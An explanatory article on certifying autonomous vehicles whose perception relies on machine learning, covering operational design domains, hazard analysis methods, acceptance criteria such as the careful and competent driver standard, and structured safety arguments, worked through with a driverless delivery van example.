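# Safety assurance of autonomous and unmanned vehicles: the evidence for certifying learned behaviour

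## Why learned behaviour is hard to certify

An autonomous vehicle chooses its own actions to reach a goal, within limits, and people set both the goal and the limits. Aerospace America's *Scaling Autonomy* distinguishes this from automation, which executes a defined task and has no delegated authority to choose. An unmanned or uncrewed vehicle has nobody on board, though a person may be steering it remotely. Many vehicles are both autonomous and unmanned. A driverless taxi plans its own way through city traffic, a drone can inspect a power line beyond its operator's sight, and a survey boat without a crew can map the seabed while keeping clear of shipping.

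Autonomous vehicles repeatedly sense their surroundings, build an internal model of them, decide and act. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues report from a 2024 expert seminar that both the sensing and the deciding usually depend on machine learning. A learned component is a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training on example data rather than from hand-written rules.

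Certification is the formal decision, by an authority or a body acting for it, that a product meets the safety requirements for its use. The requirements differ by sector and country. For road vehicles, UN News (2026) reported in June on United Nations rules that require an automated driving system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The manufacturer must demonstrate this through simulation, track testing and real-world trials, and must also show that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

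### The terms

A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some foreseeable conditions, such as a driverless delivery van moving towards a pedestrian whom its software has not registered. The pedestrian may step back, so a hazard does not always result in harm. *Risk* combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. The *operational design domain* is the conditions (places, speeds, weather, traffic) in which the developer designed the van to operate, so evidence from dry streets in daylight does not support driving it through snow at night.

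*Verification* checks a product against its written requirements, and *validation* checks whether those requirements suit the product's actual use. If the requirements for an autonomous van omit cyclists, the van can pass every verification test and still be dangerous.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The common definition also calls the argument "compelling, comprehensible and valid". *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sensibly drops those adjectives, because an argument that lacks these qualities is still a safety case. Stroud (2026) traces the idea to Lord Cullen's report on the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. Offshore operators must now submit a safety case, and most regulated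 sectors in Britain use them.

### How conventional certification works

In conventional software certification, engineers derive each step from the one before. The van's emergency braking is an example.

1. **Hazard analysis.** Engineers ask what could go wrong and how bad the result would be. If the van fails to brake for an object in its path, somebody may die. The severity sets the *assurance level*, a grade that fixes how rigorous the development must be.
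2. **Requirements.** Suppose the van travels at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), needs half a second to react, and slows by 5 metres per second every second. It covers 5 metres before the brakes act and 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres while braking. Leaving out any safety margin, the requirement is: at this speed, command full braking whenever an object in the path is 15 metres away or nearer.
3. **Design.** Engineers divide the work among modules. One measures the distance, another compares it with 15 metres, and a third commands the brakes.
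4. **Code.** Programmers write each module and record which requirement every piece of code serves. Code that serves no requirement is a warning: either somebody left out a requirement, or the software does something nobody intended.
5. **Tests.** Testers check each requirement, here with objects at perhaps 14.9, 15.0 and 15.1 metres. They also measure structural coverage, meaning how much of the code the tests exercised.

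Three tests can cover an unlimited number of distances because a reviewer can read the code and see that it contains only one comparison, so every distance below 15 metres takes the same branch as 14.9 metres. Neither the tests nor the code review would be enough alone.

The main software standard in aviation is DO-178C. Its first version dates from 1982, and the current one gained official recognition in 2013. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* describes the standard's guidance as objectives, activities that satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met. The assurance levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, which has no objectives. Rapita Systems, a supplier of verification tools, counts 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B and 62 at C. The levels differ more in how many objectives the developer must meet "with independence", which means that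 someone other than the author does the checking. That number is 33 at level A, 21 at B and 8 at C.

ISO 26262 is the counterpart of DO-178C for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, though its levels run in the opposite direction, from A (lowest) to D (highest). Graydon and Holloway note in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that ISO 26262 includes a hazard and risk assessment, whereas DO-178C leaves all safety analysis to other processes and assumes that somebody has already derived sound software requirements from that analysis.

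This makes the requirements very important. When Holloway and Graydon wrote out the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit, they observed that it rests on a separate safety process and on the system requirements. The rest of the argument shows that the software does what the requirements state. This is a weakness even for ordinary software. Graydon and Holloway cite some evidence that defective requirements cause more trouble than defective code.

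### Where learning breaks the chain

The braking rule applies to "an object in the path". Suppose the van must also recognise pedestrians at the roadside, so that it can slow down before one steps out. Developers nearly always give this task to a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often millions, called weights. They collect images in which people have marked every pedestrian. A training algorithm changes the weights little by little until the network's outputs agree well with the marks. The developers then freeze the weights and install the network in the van.

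This procedure has no equivalent of step 2. "Detect every pedestrian within 40 metres" is easy to write, but it doesn't tell a programmer how a pedestrian looks to a camera. Pedestrians crouch, push prams, carry mattresses, use wheelchairs and stand half hidden behind parked cars. Suppose engineers described them by ten attributes, such as posture, clothing, load and lighting, with five values for each. That gives 5¹⁰ combinations, about 9.8 million, and an eleventh attribute would raise the number to about 49 million. Each combination would still cover countless different images. Engineers use machine learning because nobody can write the full definition.

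The *specification gap* is the difference between what a system ought to do in its real environment and what engineers have written down. According to Troubitsyna and colleagues, one part of this gap is that engineers state requirements in terms of meaning while the network processes collections of pixels, and mapping one to the other remains an open challenge. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) examine the underlying causes of uncertainty in safety arguments about AI-based autonomous systems. They argue that engineers must close the resulting gaps in assurance before these systems can reach an integrity comparable with that of conventional ones. They say only that extensions to existing methods, combined in one framework, "may go some way" towards reducing the gaps.

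In practice, the training data serve as the detailed specification that developers lack. If the images include no wheelchair users, a network that ignores wheelchair users is perfectly consistent with its data. To identify the data as defective, an engineer needs an independent statement of what the data should contain, but the data became the specification because no complete statement of that kind was available.

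Traceability also fails for neural networks. The program that runs a network is short and mostly multiplies and adds. A reviewer can trace its lines to the requirement "run the network", but the learned behaviour is encoded in the weights, and no individual weight corresponds to a requirement such as "detect children" or "ignore posters of people".

The aviation standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence in 2019. The committee assessed whether existing standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems fit the way developers build machine learning. It published a "statement of concerns" on 30 April 2021, which SAE International issued as AIR6988, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), and EUROCAE issued as ER-022, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems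 Statement of concerns*.

Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* reported the committee's conclusion that existing standards are inadequate, at least on their own, for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and that the industry would have to develop new means of compliance. The committee's later slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), explain that existing standards assume designs made "by humans for humans", with source code that traces to functional requirements. In a learned model, the machine develops the low-level design, which people cannot directly understand or trace to a functional need.

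Test coverage is also less informative for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at two helicopter makers and an avionics company, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons of a network to some degree, so a single test case can yield 100% structural coverage. Full coverage therefore shows only that the network has been run, whereas for the braking code it showed that the tests had reached both branches.

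A frozen network is not random, and Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that it responds consistently to similar inputs. But a reviewer cannot determine from the weights which inputs the network will treat as similar. If it detects a woman in a red coat at 20 metres and again at 22, the reviewer still cannot tell whether it will detect her at 21 metres with the sun behind her. Small changes to an image can alter the output completely. Tests therefore provide a sample from which to estimate behaviour on untested inputs, and the estimate is only as good as the sample's match to real street conditions.

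When the network misses somebody, every electrical and electronic item may still be working as built. Graydon and Holloway describe the safety guidance in ISO 26262 as limited to the failure of individual items of this kind. A companion standard on "safety of the intended functionality", ISO 21448, deals with dangers that arise without a fault. The experts at the 2024 seminar found it "notoriously ambiguous" when applied to machine learning.

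A high accuracy score does not prove that the van is safe either. Suppose its network misses a pedestrian in 1 image out of 100, and the camera takes ten images in the time left for braking. If the misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰, which is negligible. But if the network misses certain people because of how they look, it misses them in all ten images, and the van may fail to see one pedestrian in a hundred. The accuracy score is the same in both cases. This is why Troubitsyna and colleagues insist that safety is a property of the whole system, and call a "safety metric" for a learned component a contradiction.

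Much of the old practice still applies. *The Safety of Autonomy*, a systematic approach to assuring autonomous systems, affirms that established principles, such as searching for single points of failure, still hold, but that existing methods need additions or revision. The conventional chain works unchanged for the van's brakes, power supply and 15-metre rule.

Regulators have so far limited which learned components they will consider. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency will not at first accept learned components that include items at level A or B, the two strictest levels. The FAA began with a level D function, a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to a pilot. The joint committee has drafted a dedicated standard, ED-324/ARP6983. In June, ELISA (2026) listed it as due for publication at the end of the year.

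### The evidence problem

Without a full specification, traceable code or meaningful coverage, a developer has to support the safety case with other evidence, and every available kind has a serious weakness.

Operating records are too short to show that a vehicle meets a strict safety target. Aviation's usual limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous running for one vehicle. Simulation can supply far more hours and far more rare and dangerous situations, but it is useful as evidence only if the simulated camera images, road surfaces and pedestrians are realistic enough to cause the same mistakes as real ones.

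Developers can also present evidence that they worked carefully, such as records of data reviews, version control and training, but this evidence does not measure behaviour. Graydon and Holloway point out that the same is true of DO-178C. Its requirements concern things an assessor can check, such as whether reviews took place, and none directly measures the software's contribution to safety, or even its correctness. They are not convinced when defenders of the standard cite aviation's excellent safety record, because nobody has measured the correlation between compliance and safety, and careful developers might have produced safe software under any standard. Learned components have no such record, so an assessor has even less basis for accepting process evidence for them than for conventional avionics.

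Experience is also hard to apply to new systems, because a rule that guards against past mistakes helps only as far as the new system resembles the old ones. Graydon and Holloway give the example of a ban on most backward jumps in code, which may have prevented errors in assembly language but cannot apply to software in most modern languages. Accident statistics for ordinary vans are similarly limited as evidence about the delivery van, because they describe vehicles with drivers, who get tired and look at their phones but rarely mistake a person carrying a mattress for furniture. The statistics also don't show how pedestrians will behave at a crossing when there is no driver to make eye contact with.

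## Defining the operation, its hazards and the safety level required

Before gathering evidence, a developer has to state where and when the vehicle will operate, what could go wrong there and how much risk is acceptable. The running example is a driverless van that delivers parcels from a depot to homes in one town. Its target is at most one serious-injury crash per 10 million miles, counting every crash involving the van that seriously injures or kills someone, whoever is at fault.

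### Writing the operational design domain

Under the international standard ISO 34501, an operational design domain can also include the time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent. A related standard, ISO 34503, sorts the domain's conditions into scenery (such as lanes and junctions), environment (such as rain and fog) and dynamic elements (such as other road users). The British Standards Institution's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023 guide* (2025) gives practical help with applying ISO 34503.

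A condition is precise enough to test if two people with the same measurements would always agree on whether the van is inside its domain. They might disagree about whether drizzle at dusk counts as "good weather in the daytime". The van's developer could tighten its description like this:

| Condition | Too loose to test | Testable |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Residential streets | Streets marked on a dated map of the town |
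| Speed | Low speed | At most 10 metres per second (36 km/h) |
| Rain | No heavy rain | At most 2.5 millimetres per hour |
| Light | Daytime | Between sunrise and sunset |
| Road surface | Not slippery | Enough grip to slow by 5 metres per second every second |
| People | Pedestrians | Adults, children, wheelchair users, people carrying large objects |

The 15-metre braking rule depends on the road surface. If the road is so slippery that the van slows by only 2.5 metres per second every second, the van covers 5 metres before the brakes act and 10²/(2 × 2.5) = 20 metres while braking. It needs 25 metres to stop, so the rule is unsafe even if the software follows it perfectly.

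Skoglund, Warg and colleagues wrote a domain as computer code in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025). Their template accepts lane widths only between 2.7 and 3.2 metres. It has no default for which side of the road traffic drives on, so an engineer has to choose. Software can check a domain in this form for errors and pass it to testing tools. ASAM, which develops standards for automotive simulation and testing, also wants its domain format to be measurable, verifiable and readable by machines and people.

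The developer must also decide whether conditions that the description doesn't mention are excluded, as in a restrictive definition, or included, as in a permissive one. If nobody thought about horses, a restrictive definition means the van may not drive among them until somebody adds them to the description. Under a permissive definition, the developer has claimed that the van is safe around horses without considering them. Skoglund and colleagues chose the restrictive form, which is better for a safety case.

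Even a restrictive list can hide important differences if its categories are too broad. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot whose domain includes "doors". Some doors are translucent, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, may not detect them. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, the guidance recommends listing children and adults separately. It also warns against too much detail, because the number of combinations soon becomes too large to analyse.

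Nobody can work out what share of a domain the tests have covered without knowing where the domain ends, which is why *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) warns against "fuzzy" boundaries.

If the domain is too narrow, the vehicle will often leave it. Suppose the van's domain sets twelve conditions, and each holds for 99% of the working day. If they vary independently, all twelve hold for about 89% of the time (0.99¹²). The van would be outside its domain for about 55 minutes of an eight-hour day, and every exit could leave it stopped in a traffic lane or waiting for remote help.

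Whatever limits are chosen, the van can still leave its operating domain, since a hailstorm can start while it is halfway down a street. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) therefore includes a separate claim in the safety argument that the vehicle causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its domain. Hawkins and colleagues also describe a "reduced operating domain", with extra restrictions that apply in particular circumstances. On the slippery road, for example, the van could slow to 5 metres per second. It would then stop within 2.5 + 5²/(2 × 2.5) = 7.5 metres, well inside the 15 metres the braking rule allows.

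Experts usually define the domain by hand early in development. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes constructing it from recorded data instead. Each recorded situation becomes an anchor point for a mathematical function that marks out the conditions around it. This could reveal conditions the experts forgot. However, a gap in the data may mean that a condition never occurs or that nobody recorded it, and only someone who knows the operation can tell which.

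The domain sets limits, and the *operational profile* describes how often each kind of situation occurs within them in real use, as a probability distribution. Two vans can have the same domain but very different profiles if only one of them makes most of its deliveries near schools at closing time.

### Finding the hazards of a new operation

Without relevant accident records, engineers have to work out the hazards of a new service from its design and the planned operation.

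One established method is guide-word analysis, usually called HAZOP (hazard and operability study), which the British chemical company ICI developed in the 1960s. A team takes each function of the system and applies a fixed list of words to it, such as "no", "more", "less", "late" and "other than". For the van's braking, "no" could mean that the van doesn't brake for a pedestrian, "more" that it brakes hard for a plastic bag and the car behind hits the van, and "late" that it recognises the pedestrian with only 8 metres left. The fixed list makes it harder to skip an awkward question, but the team considers one function at a time and can miss accidents in which every function works as intended.

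System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was designed to find such accidents. It treats safety as a problem of control and has four steps:

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The loss is an injured person. One hazard is that the van is closer to a pedestrian than its stopping distance.
2. **Draw the control structure.** A remote supervisor gives orders to the driving software, which commands the brakes and motor. Camera images and status messages travel back the other way.
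3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** For each command, the team asks whether it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. **Explain how each could happen.** The team looks for causes in the equipment, the software, the people and the information that passes between them.

Suppose the van has stopped because of an uncertain object detection, and the supervisor orders it to continue. The supervisor's screen shows an empty road, but a child is crouching beside the front wheel, outside the camera's view. The software treats the order as confirmation that the way is clear. No part has failed, and a guide-word study of the brakes alone would probably miss the problem. The team should find it at step 3 of STPA if they included the supervisor in the diagram.

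Hawkins and colleagues concentrate on the decisions that an autonomous system makes. Their analysts break each operating scenario into steps and mark the points where the system has to choose. At each of these points they compare what is really there with what the system believes is there, and then go through the available options. One of their examples is an autonomous car at a roundabout:

| Cyclist present? | Car's belief | Decision | Outcome |
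|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Cyclist | Enter | Collision with the cyclist |
| Yes | No cyclist | Enter | Collision with the cyclist |
| Yes | Cyclist | Wait | Safe |
| No | Cyclist | Wait | Possible collision from behind |
| No | No cyclist | Enter | Safe |

The first two rows describe the same hazardous scenario because Hawkins and colleagues define a hazardous scenario by the real situation and the system's decision, and treat the system's belief as a possible cause. This definition is useful for learned components because engineers can write the requirement "do not enter when a cyclist is approaching from the right" without knowing how a neural network might miss the cyclist. The fourth row shows that excessive caution can also cause harm.

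ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for dangers that arise without a fault, sorts situations by whether the developer knows about them and whether the system handles them safely:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The van stops for an adult on a crossing in daylight | The van misses pedestrians who have the low sun behind them |
| **Unknown** | Unforeseen situations that the van would handle well | Unforeseen situations in which the van would cause harm |

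The developer tries to eliminate the unsafe situations in the right-hand column. Known ones can be removed by changing the design or the domain, for example by adding a radar or keeping the van off west-facing streets in the evening. Unknown ones must first be discovered through analysis, simulation and driving. A narrower domain also helps because it contains fewer situations of any kind.

None of these methods can produce a complete list. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) accepts that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation, and Hawkins and colleagues reach the same conclusion about urban streets. They recommend independent review, simulation and comparison of the list with records from vehicles in operation. That comparison can also provide an estimate of how much is still missing.

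### Estimating what the list misses

Suppose the van drives 100,000 miles with a safety driver on board, and the developer logs 2,000 unusual events. Analysts sort them into types, such as "person carrying a large object" or "loose animal", and find that 40 events are of types that appear only once in the log. The Good-Turing rule, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next unusual event will be of a new type:

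chance of a new type ≈ (events of types seen exactly once) / (all events) = 40 / 2,000 = 2%

This works because the next event should be much like one drawn at random from the log. Of the 2,000 logged events, 40 are of a type seen only once, so a randomly drawn event has a 40 in 2,000 chance of being of a type that doesn't appear among the other 1,999.

The estimate's margin of error also depends on the number of types seen exactly twice. If there are 30 of those, the standard error is about √(40 + 2 × 30) / 2,000 = 0.5%, so the true chance is probably between 1% and 3%.

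Even 2% matters given the van's target. The van met an unusual event every 50 miles, so at 2% it would meet a new type about every 2,500 miles. Over 10 million miles that would be 4,000 encounters with types of event that nobody had analysed. A single serious injury in those encounters would use up everything the target allows. The rate of new types should fall as the log grows, but the developer would need to show that it had fallen.

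The rule assumes that future events come from the same source as past ones. A log that covers only the summer can't be used to predict what the van will meet in November, when people wear dark coats and leaves cover the road markings. The same problem arises if the town legalises electric scooters or the developer extends the service to another district. After any such change, the count has to start again for the new conditions.

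The total number of events can also mislead when events are clustered. One carnival could produce 50 events of the same few types in an afternoon, which would raise the total but add little information about ordinary days.

The result also depends on how analysts define a type. If they split "person carrying a large object" into mattresses, ladders and surfboards, they will probably find more types that occur only once, and the estimate will rise even though the streets haven't changed. Analysts should therefore set the categories before counting.

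The most serious limitation for a learned component is that the log contains only events that a person or system detected. If the van fails to detect a pedestrian and nobody else records the encounter, the encounter isn't counted. A safety driver or a separate set of sensors can reduce this problem. The rule also estimates only how often new types of event will appear, so engineers still have to judge how dangerous they might be.

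### Choosing an acceptance criterion

An *acceptance criterion* is the level of safety that the evidence must demonstrate. Regulators and developers use four main kinds.

The required safety level can be set as a fixed numerical rate, such as aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours or the van's target. ISO 21448 also requires developers to set quantitative criteria but leaves the numbers to them. The required measurements, the number of crashes and the distance driven, are simple. The advantage of a fixed rate is that it can be clear when the evidence falls short.

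Britain's Department for Transport (DfT) considered a numerical standard for its new safety principles and decided against it. In its consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), it argues that early deployments will be too small to produce statistically significant results. It adds that police crash records are unreliable in some areas, and that crash counts become available only after the government has authorised a vehicle. These are good reasons not to make a crash rate the only test for authorisation, but weaker reasons to have no number at all, because without one it is hard to say how much evidence is enough.

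A single average rate can also hide a much higher rate in one area. Suppose the van drives 90% of its miles in quiet suburbs, with 0.05 serious-injury crashes per million miles, and 10% in the town centre, with 0.55. The average is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.10 per million miles. The van meets its target exactly, but its crash rate in the town centre is eleven times its rate in the suburbs.

**Better than the average human driver.** The technical report ISO/TR 4804 includes this criterion under the name "positive risk balance", and companies use it when they publish comparisons with human drivers. One of them is Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. Its safety page gives a human benchmark of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, adjusted to the areas where its cars drive. The van's target of 0.10 is about half of that. The benchmark varies greatly from place to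 place, however:

| Area | Human benchmark (serious-injury crashes per million miles) | Van's target as a share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.10 | 100% |
| Los Angeles | 0.15 | 67% |
| Austin | 0.17 | 59% |
| Atlanta | 0.22 | 45% |
| San Francisco | 0.39 | 26% |
| All five | 0.21 | 48% |

A van that only just met its target would be no safer than the average driver in Phoenix, but about four times as safe as the average driver in San Francisco. The developer therefore needs a benchmark for the town where the van will work.

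The average can also hide a shift of harm from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in the van's town have 21 serious-injury crashes per 100 million miles, 5 of them with pedestrian victims. If the van has 10 over the same distance, 8 of them with pedestrian victims, the total falls by more than half but crashes that seriously injure pedestrians rise by 60%. Developers can detect this by separating crash data by type of victim, as Waymo does for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

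Some critics consider the average driver too low a standard. DfT's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a summary of 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence, records the argument that the public expects much more of automated vehicles than of human drivers, as it does of railways and airlines. Respondents also pointed out that statistics on human drivers are rarely specific to one operational design domain.

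Britain has chosen **a careful and competent driver** as its standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer than they would otherwise be. DfT published a draft in June 2026 that proposed a level of safety "equivalent to" that of such drivers, not better. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. After a parliamentary debate, Salisbury (2026) reported in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* that the principles were still a draft on 27 November. They take effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve them.

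*Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that the law on human driving already uses the standard to judge whether somebody is driving safely. DfT considers it stricter than average driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. But the call for evidence produced no agreed definition, and participants in six public workshops often found the phrase ambiguous.

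DfT's solution is to describe how a vehicle should behave. Its ten draft principles include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to road and weather conditions, and driving autonomously only within the vehicle's design limits. Assessors can observe much of this before a vehicle enters service, and two British agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific benchmark, a driver good enough to enter the national training programme for examiners.

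DfT expects vehicles that show these behaviours to be, taken together, as safe as careful and competent drivers. But showing these behaviours is weaker evidence of safety for a learned component than for a person. A short driving test is informative about people because examiners know how people fail, and someone who notices nine pedestrians will almost certainly notice the tenth. The van might pass the same test, driving smoothly and signalling correctly, yet still miss one pedestrian in a hundred because of how that person looks.

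The draft addresses unequal harm. Under principle 6, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", and under principle 10, they should be compared with human drivers in similar places and circumstances. The draft doesn't define how large an increase would be disproportionate, so a developer and a regulator could disagree over the same pedestrian figures.

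ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both use the **absence of unreasonable risk** as a criterion, and the new United Nations rules on automated driving combine it with the benchmark of a competent and careful driver. No single quantity measures it, so assessors examine whether the developer has found the hazards, reduced each as far as can reasonably be expected, and justified the *residual risk* that remains after all safety measures and tests. Assessors can therefore apply the criterion before any crash data exist. They can also find a single hazard unacceptable, such as poor detection of wheelchair users, even if the total risk is low.

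The test is weak because "unreasonable" depends on who is judging. Some respondents told DfT that the term was too vague to apply and might conflict with the Act, which uses the phrase "acceptably safe". Unequal harm can still go unnoticed if the developer presents only an overall risk figure and the assessor doesn't ask for more.

A developer can combine the criteria, for example by keeping the van's overall target and adding separate limits for each district and each group of road users. But separate limits need more evidence. If pedestrians may be the victims in at most a fifth of the permitted crashes, their limit is one serious-injury crash per 50 million miles, and demonstrating it from driving records alone takes five times as many miles as demonstrating the overall target.

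## Writing the safety argument

The van's developer has a domain, a list of hazards and a target, and will soon have test results. Someone must still explain why those results show that the van meets the target. If the van stopped for 500 test dummies, an assessor needs to know which hazard the tests address, why a dummy is a fair substitute for a person, and what else must be true for the van to be safe.

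### Claims, evidence and Goal Structuring Notation

A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the van stops within 15 metres on a wet road". *Evidence* is a record that supports a claim, such as a braking test report, and the *argument* is the reasoning that connects the two. *Context* is the information a reader needs to interpret a claim, such as the definition of the operational design domain. An *assumption* is a statement that the developer relies on but does not support in the argument. "The van is acceptably safe" is too broad for one test to support, so engineers divide it into narrower claims until they can support each one with evidence.

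Engineers can write the safety argument as ordinary prose, but unsupported claims are hard to spot in a long document. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, shows the argument as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

| Element | Shape | Example for the van |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The van stops in time for people who step into the road |
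| Strategy (how a claim divides into others) | Parallelogram | Consider each type of pedestrian in turn |
| Solution (evidence) | Circle | Report on track tests with dummies |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Map of permitted streets |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | The brakes receive their scheduled maintenance |
| Undeveloped goal | Rectangle with a small diamond below | A claim that still lacks evidence |

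A solid arrowhead means "supported by" and a hollow one means "in the context of". A small black square marks a step that needs a separate argument to justify confidence in it.

### A pedestrian behind a parked vehicle

Suppose the van is travelling at 10 metres per second along a row of parked vehicles, and a woman steps out from behind one of them 10 metres ahead. The software obeys the 15-metre braking rule as soon as she appears, but the van still covers 5 metres before the brakes act. It has only 5 metres left to brake, so it hits her at √(10² − 2 × 5 × 5) = 7.1 metres per second, or about 25 km/h.

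The van therefore has to slow down before anyone appears. At 7.5 metres per second it needs 7.5 × 0.5 + 7.5²/(2 × 5) = 9.4 metres, and it stops just in time.

The developer decides that this hazard may account for a tenth of the permitted crashes. The top claim is then: "Within its domain, the van seriously injures a person who steps out from behind a parked vehicle at most once per 100 million miles." The context is the domain and the definition of a serious injury. One assumption is that the domain's limit on slippery roads guarantees enough grip. The strategy is to consider each thing the van must do, and then the cases in which it cannot stop. This produces four claims:

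| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The van slows to 7.5 metres per second wherever parked vehicles could hide a person | Speed logs from every permitted street, compared with the positions of parked vehicles |
| It detects people as soon as they become visible | Detection results for adults, children, wheelchair users and people carrying large objects, in all permitted light and rain |
| It stops within 9.4 metres of a person becoming visible | Braking tests with a full load on the most slippery permitted surface, and measurements of the delay between camera image and braking |
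| People rarely step out less than 10 metres ahead, and the van seldom injures them seriously when they do | Recordings of pedestrians in the town, and injury statistics by impact speed |

The last of these claims is necessary because slowing down doesn't protect everyone. If the woman steps out 6 metres ahead, the van still hits her at 5.8 metres per second (21 km/h).

The detection claim also needs a number, which the developer can derive from the top claim. Suppose the recordings suggest that somebody steps out in front of the van once every 1,000 miles, or 100,000 times in 100 million miles, and that one in ten of the people it fails to detect is seriously injured, because most step back or escape with bruises. The van may miss at most 1 person in 10,000, since 100,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1, and even that leaves no allowance for injuries caused by late braking or by people stepping out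 too close to the van. A network that detected 99% of pedestrians would cause 100 serious injuries over the same distance, but without this calculation a reviewer could accept that score as evidence that "the van detects pedestrians reliably".

### SACE, stage by stage

The fragment covers one hazard, but a full safety case needs a method for producing hundreds of such claims and checking that they fit together. Hawkins and colleagues provide one in SACE, the York guidance whose hazard analysis appeared in the previous section. Its two top-level claims are that the vehicle is sufficiently safe inside its operating domain and that it remains so outside it. Each of the eight stages produces documents, which the developer then uses to fill in a GSN template. Version 1.1, from July 2026, mainly revises the final stage.

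1. **Operating context.** The developer defines what the vehicle does by itself, its domain and the situations it will meet there. For the van, this would include stating that depot staff load the parcels. Experienced reviewers then check that nothing relevant is missing.
2. **Hazardous scenarios.** Analysts examine each decision the vehicle makes, as in the roundabout example, and validate the resulting list.
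3. **Safe operating concept.** Engineers write safety requirements for the whole vehicle in terms of behaviour that an observer could see. "Slow to 7.5 metres per second beside parked vehicles" belongs here, and a requirement on the camera does not.
4. **Safety requirements.** Engineers divide each requirement among the components, level by level, and explain why the detailed versions preserve the original intent. The van has 10 metres in which to stop and needs 9.4, so there are about 0.6 metres to spare. At 7.5 metres per second, the camera, network and brakes together can be late by only 0.08 seconds.
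5. **Design.** The developer justifies each important design decision, including any backup components. Two identical cameras have identical limitations, so a second camera adds little protection against low sun. A sensor of a different type would add more.
6. **Hazardous failures.** A design can meet every requirement and still do something else that is dangerous. Analysts look for such behaviour with guide words, including two suggested for autonomous systems, "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible". The van's network might detect a pedestrian in alternate images, for example, or report a plausible but wrong distance.
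7. **Operation outside the domain.** The developer shows that the vehicle recognises the boundary, crosses it safely and has a strategy for minimising risk beyond it. Handing control to a person may be too slow. Hawkins and colleagues mention drivers who needed around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering, and in that time the van would travel 350 metres at full speed.
8. **Verification.** For each requirement, the developer argues that the vehicle passed its tests, that there were enough of them, that the testers worked in a trustworthy way, and that the test platform was sufficiently like the real vehicle. Mathematical proof can replace or supplement tests if the proven model represents the vehicle accurately.

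The stages form a loop, because a failure found at stage 6 may call for a new requirement at stage 4 or a narrower domain at stage 1.

SACE takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input, so a developer can complete all eight stages without correcting a poor acceptance criterion. It covers only the work before a vehicle enters service. AMLAS, York's companion guidance on machine learning, covers learned components.

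ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products first published in 2020, is more useful for checking the content of a finished safety case. It requires a safety case and lists topics to address, with many examples of hazards and common mistakes. Developers who leave out certain items must explain why. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, cite UL 4600 as an example of outcome-based assurance, which sets high-level objectives without prescribing how to meet them. The standard also requires independent assessment and measurements in service that could reveal a false claim. But it sets no target crash rate, so two vans with very different targets could both conform.

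### NASA's Swift aircraft

Real safety cases are often confidential, but NASA published part of one for Swift, an electric unmanned aircraft with two ground stations. *Automating the Generation of Heterogeneous Aviation Safety Cases* (Denney, Pai and Pohl, 2011) presents one continuous argument from the safety of the whole system down to individual lines of code. The team wrote the upper part by hand from a hazard analysis. For the lower part, the program AutoCert proved that code controlling the ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft, matched a mathematical specification. The team then converted the proofs automatically into claims and evidence.

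The argument was best supported at its lowest level, where the proofs for two detailed requirements covered 47 of the 51 relevant lines of code. The automated process generated 152 of the fragment's 220 claims, about three per line of code. At that rate, a complete case for the flight software would be far too large for anyone to read in full.

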